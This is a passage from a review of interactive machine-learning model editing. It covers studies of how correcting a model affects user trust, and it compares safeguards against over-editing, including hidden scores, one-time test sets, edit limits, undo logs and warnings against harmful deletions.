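Editors may also misjudge how good their model is after working on it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 photographs. Some participants corrected the boxes and believed the system learned from their corrections. Others only said whether the boxes were right. Depending on the group, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

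People who gave corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effects were fairly small. The researchers suspect that correcting an error makes it more memorable. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) also found, in a study of 17 students, that trust dropped when people saw a system make mistakes.

Participants could still tell whether the system was getting better or worse, though they were less reliable at estimating its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues did not study edits to components, and their participants had to correct every error they saw. If the effect carries over to such edits, an editor might keep deleting components from a model that was already good enough.

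### Which safeguards work?

Few of the obvious safeguards have been the subject of a controlled test with people who edit models.

| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores while editing | Chance gains | Used, but not compared with visible scores |
| A test set used once | Chance gains | Detected a false gain among 25 editors |
| Correcting for what the user saw | Double use of data | Tested with one group of 22 users |
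| Group results with uncertainty | Harm to small groups | Proposed |
| A log with undo | Mistakes the editor notices | Built into tools, effect not measured |
| Several raters | Individual mistakes | Used, but not compared with fewer raters |
| A limit on edits | Chance gains | Proposed |
| Refusing costly deletions | Loss of necessary evidence | Tested, with one override |

Hiding scores from the people editing a model removes the temptation to react to random changes in them. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study, participants who pruned concepts saw no accuracy figures until the end, and on average they improved their models. Of Taka and colleagues' two loan studies, only the second showed participants the effects of their feedback, and its pooled results were worse. This comparison is rough because the model and its initial fairness also differed between the studies. Hiding every score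 would also conceal a collapse in accuracy for one class, so a tool could hide small changes but warn about large ones.

Hiding scores and refusing deletions both conflict with established design advice. According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), *Principles of Explanatory Debugging* recommends showing users what effects their feedback has and always honouring it, because people may stop giving feedback if the system ignores them. Refusing a deletion but giving an explanation and an alternative, such as the new prototypes Proto-RSet offers, may be a reasonable compromise.

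A separate test set reveals over-editing but doesn't prevent it. It stops working once an editor changes the model in response to the test score, because it has then become another development set. Wu and colleagues suggest a reusable holdout set, which uses techniques from data privacy to limit what repeated scores reveal about individual examples, but they did not try it with editors.

Miettinen cites a proof that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can give valid answers to more than about n³ questions from n examples if each question may depend on earlier answers. With 400 examples, the limit is about 64 million questions, far more than any editor will ask, but picking the best of even a few dozen noisy scores can mislead an editor.

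A limit on edits should therefore count the deletions an editor tries as well as those they keep. In the example with 400 images, the best of five useless deletions appears to gain 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the best of 30. But a strict limit would also stop an editor from removing a confound that many components share, so the right limit depends on the model.

Edits are easy to undo, and *Principles of Explanatory Debugging* and *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* both describe tools that let people do so. But people undo only what they recognise as a mistake, and the practitioners who edited film-review classifiers had little reason to suspect one because their development scores rose. A log of edits is more useful if someone later tests the saved versions on new data. Wu and colleagues suggest a system that automatically returns to earlier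 versions and gives conflicting feedback less weight.

The most direct evidence is for refusing harmful deletions. The skin lesion classifier kept its accuracy when Donnelly and colleagues heeded the warning and lost accuracy when they ignored it. This evidence comes from one deletion in one network, and because the warning depends on average training loss, it could still miss harm to a small group.
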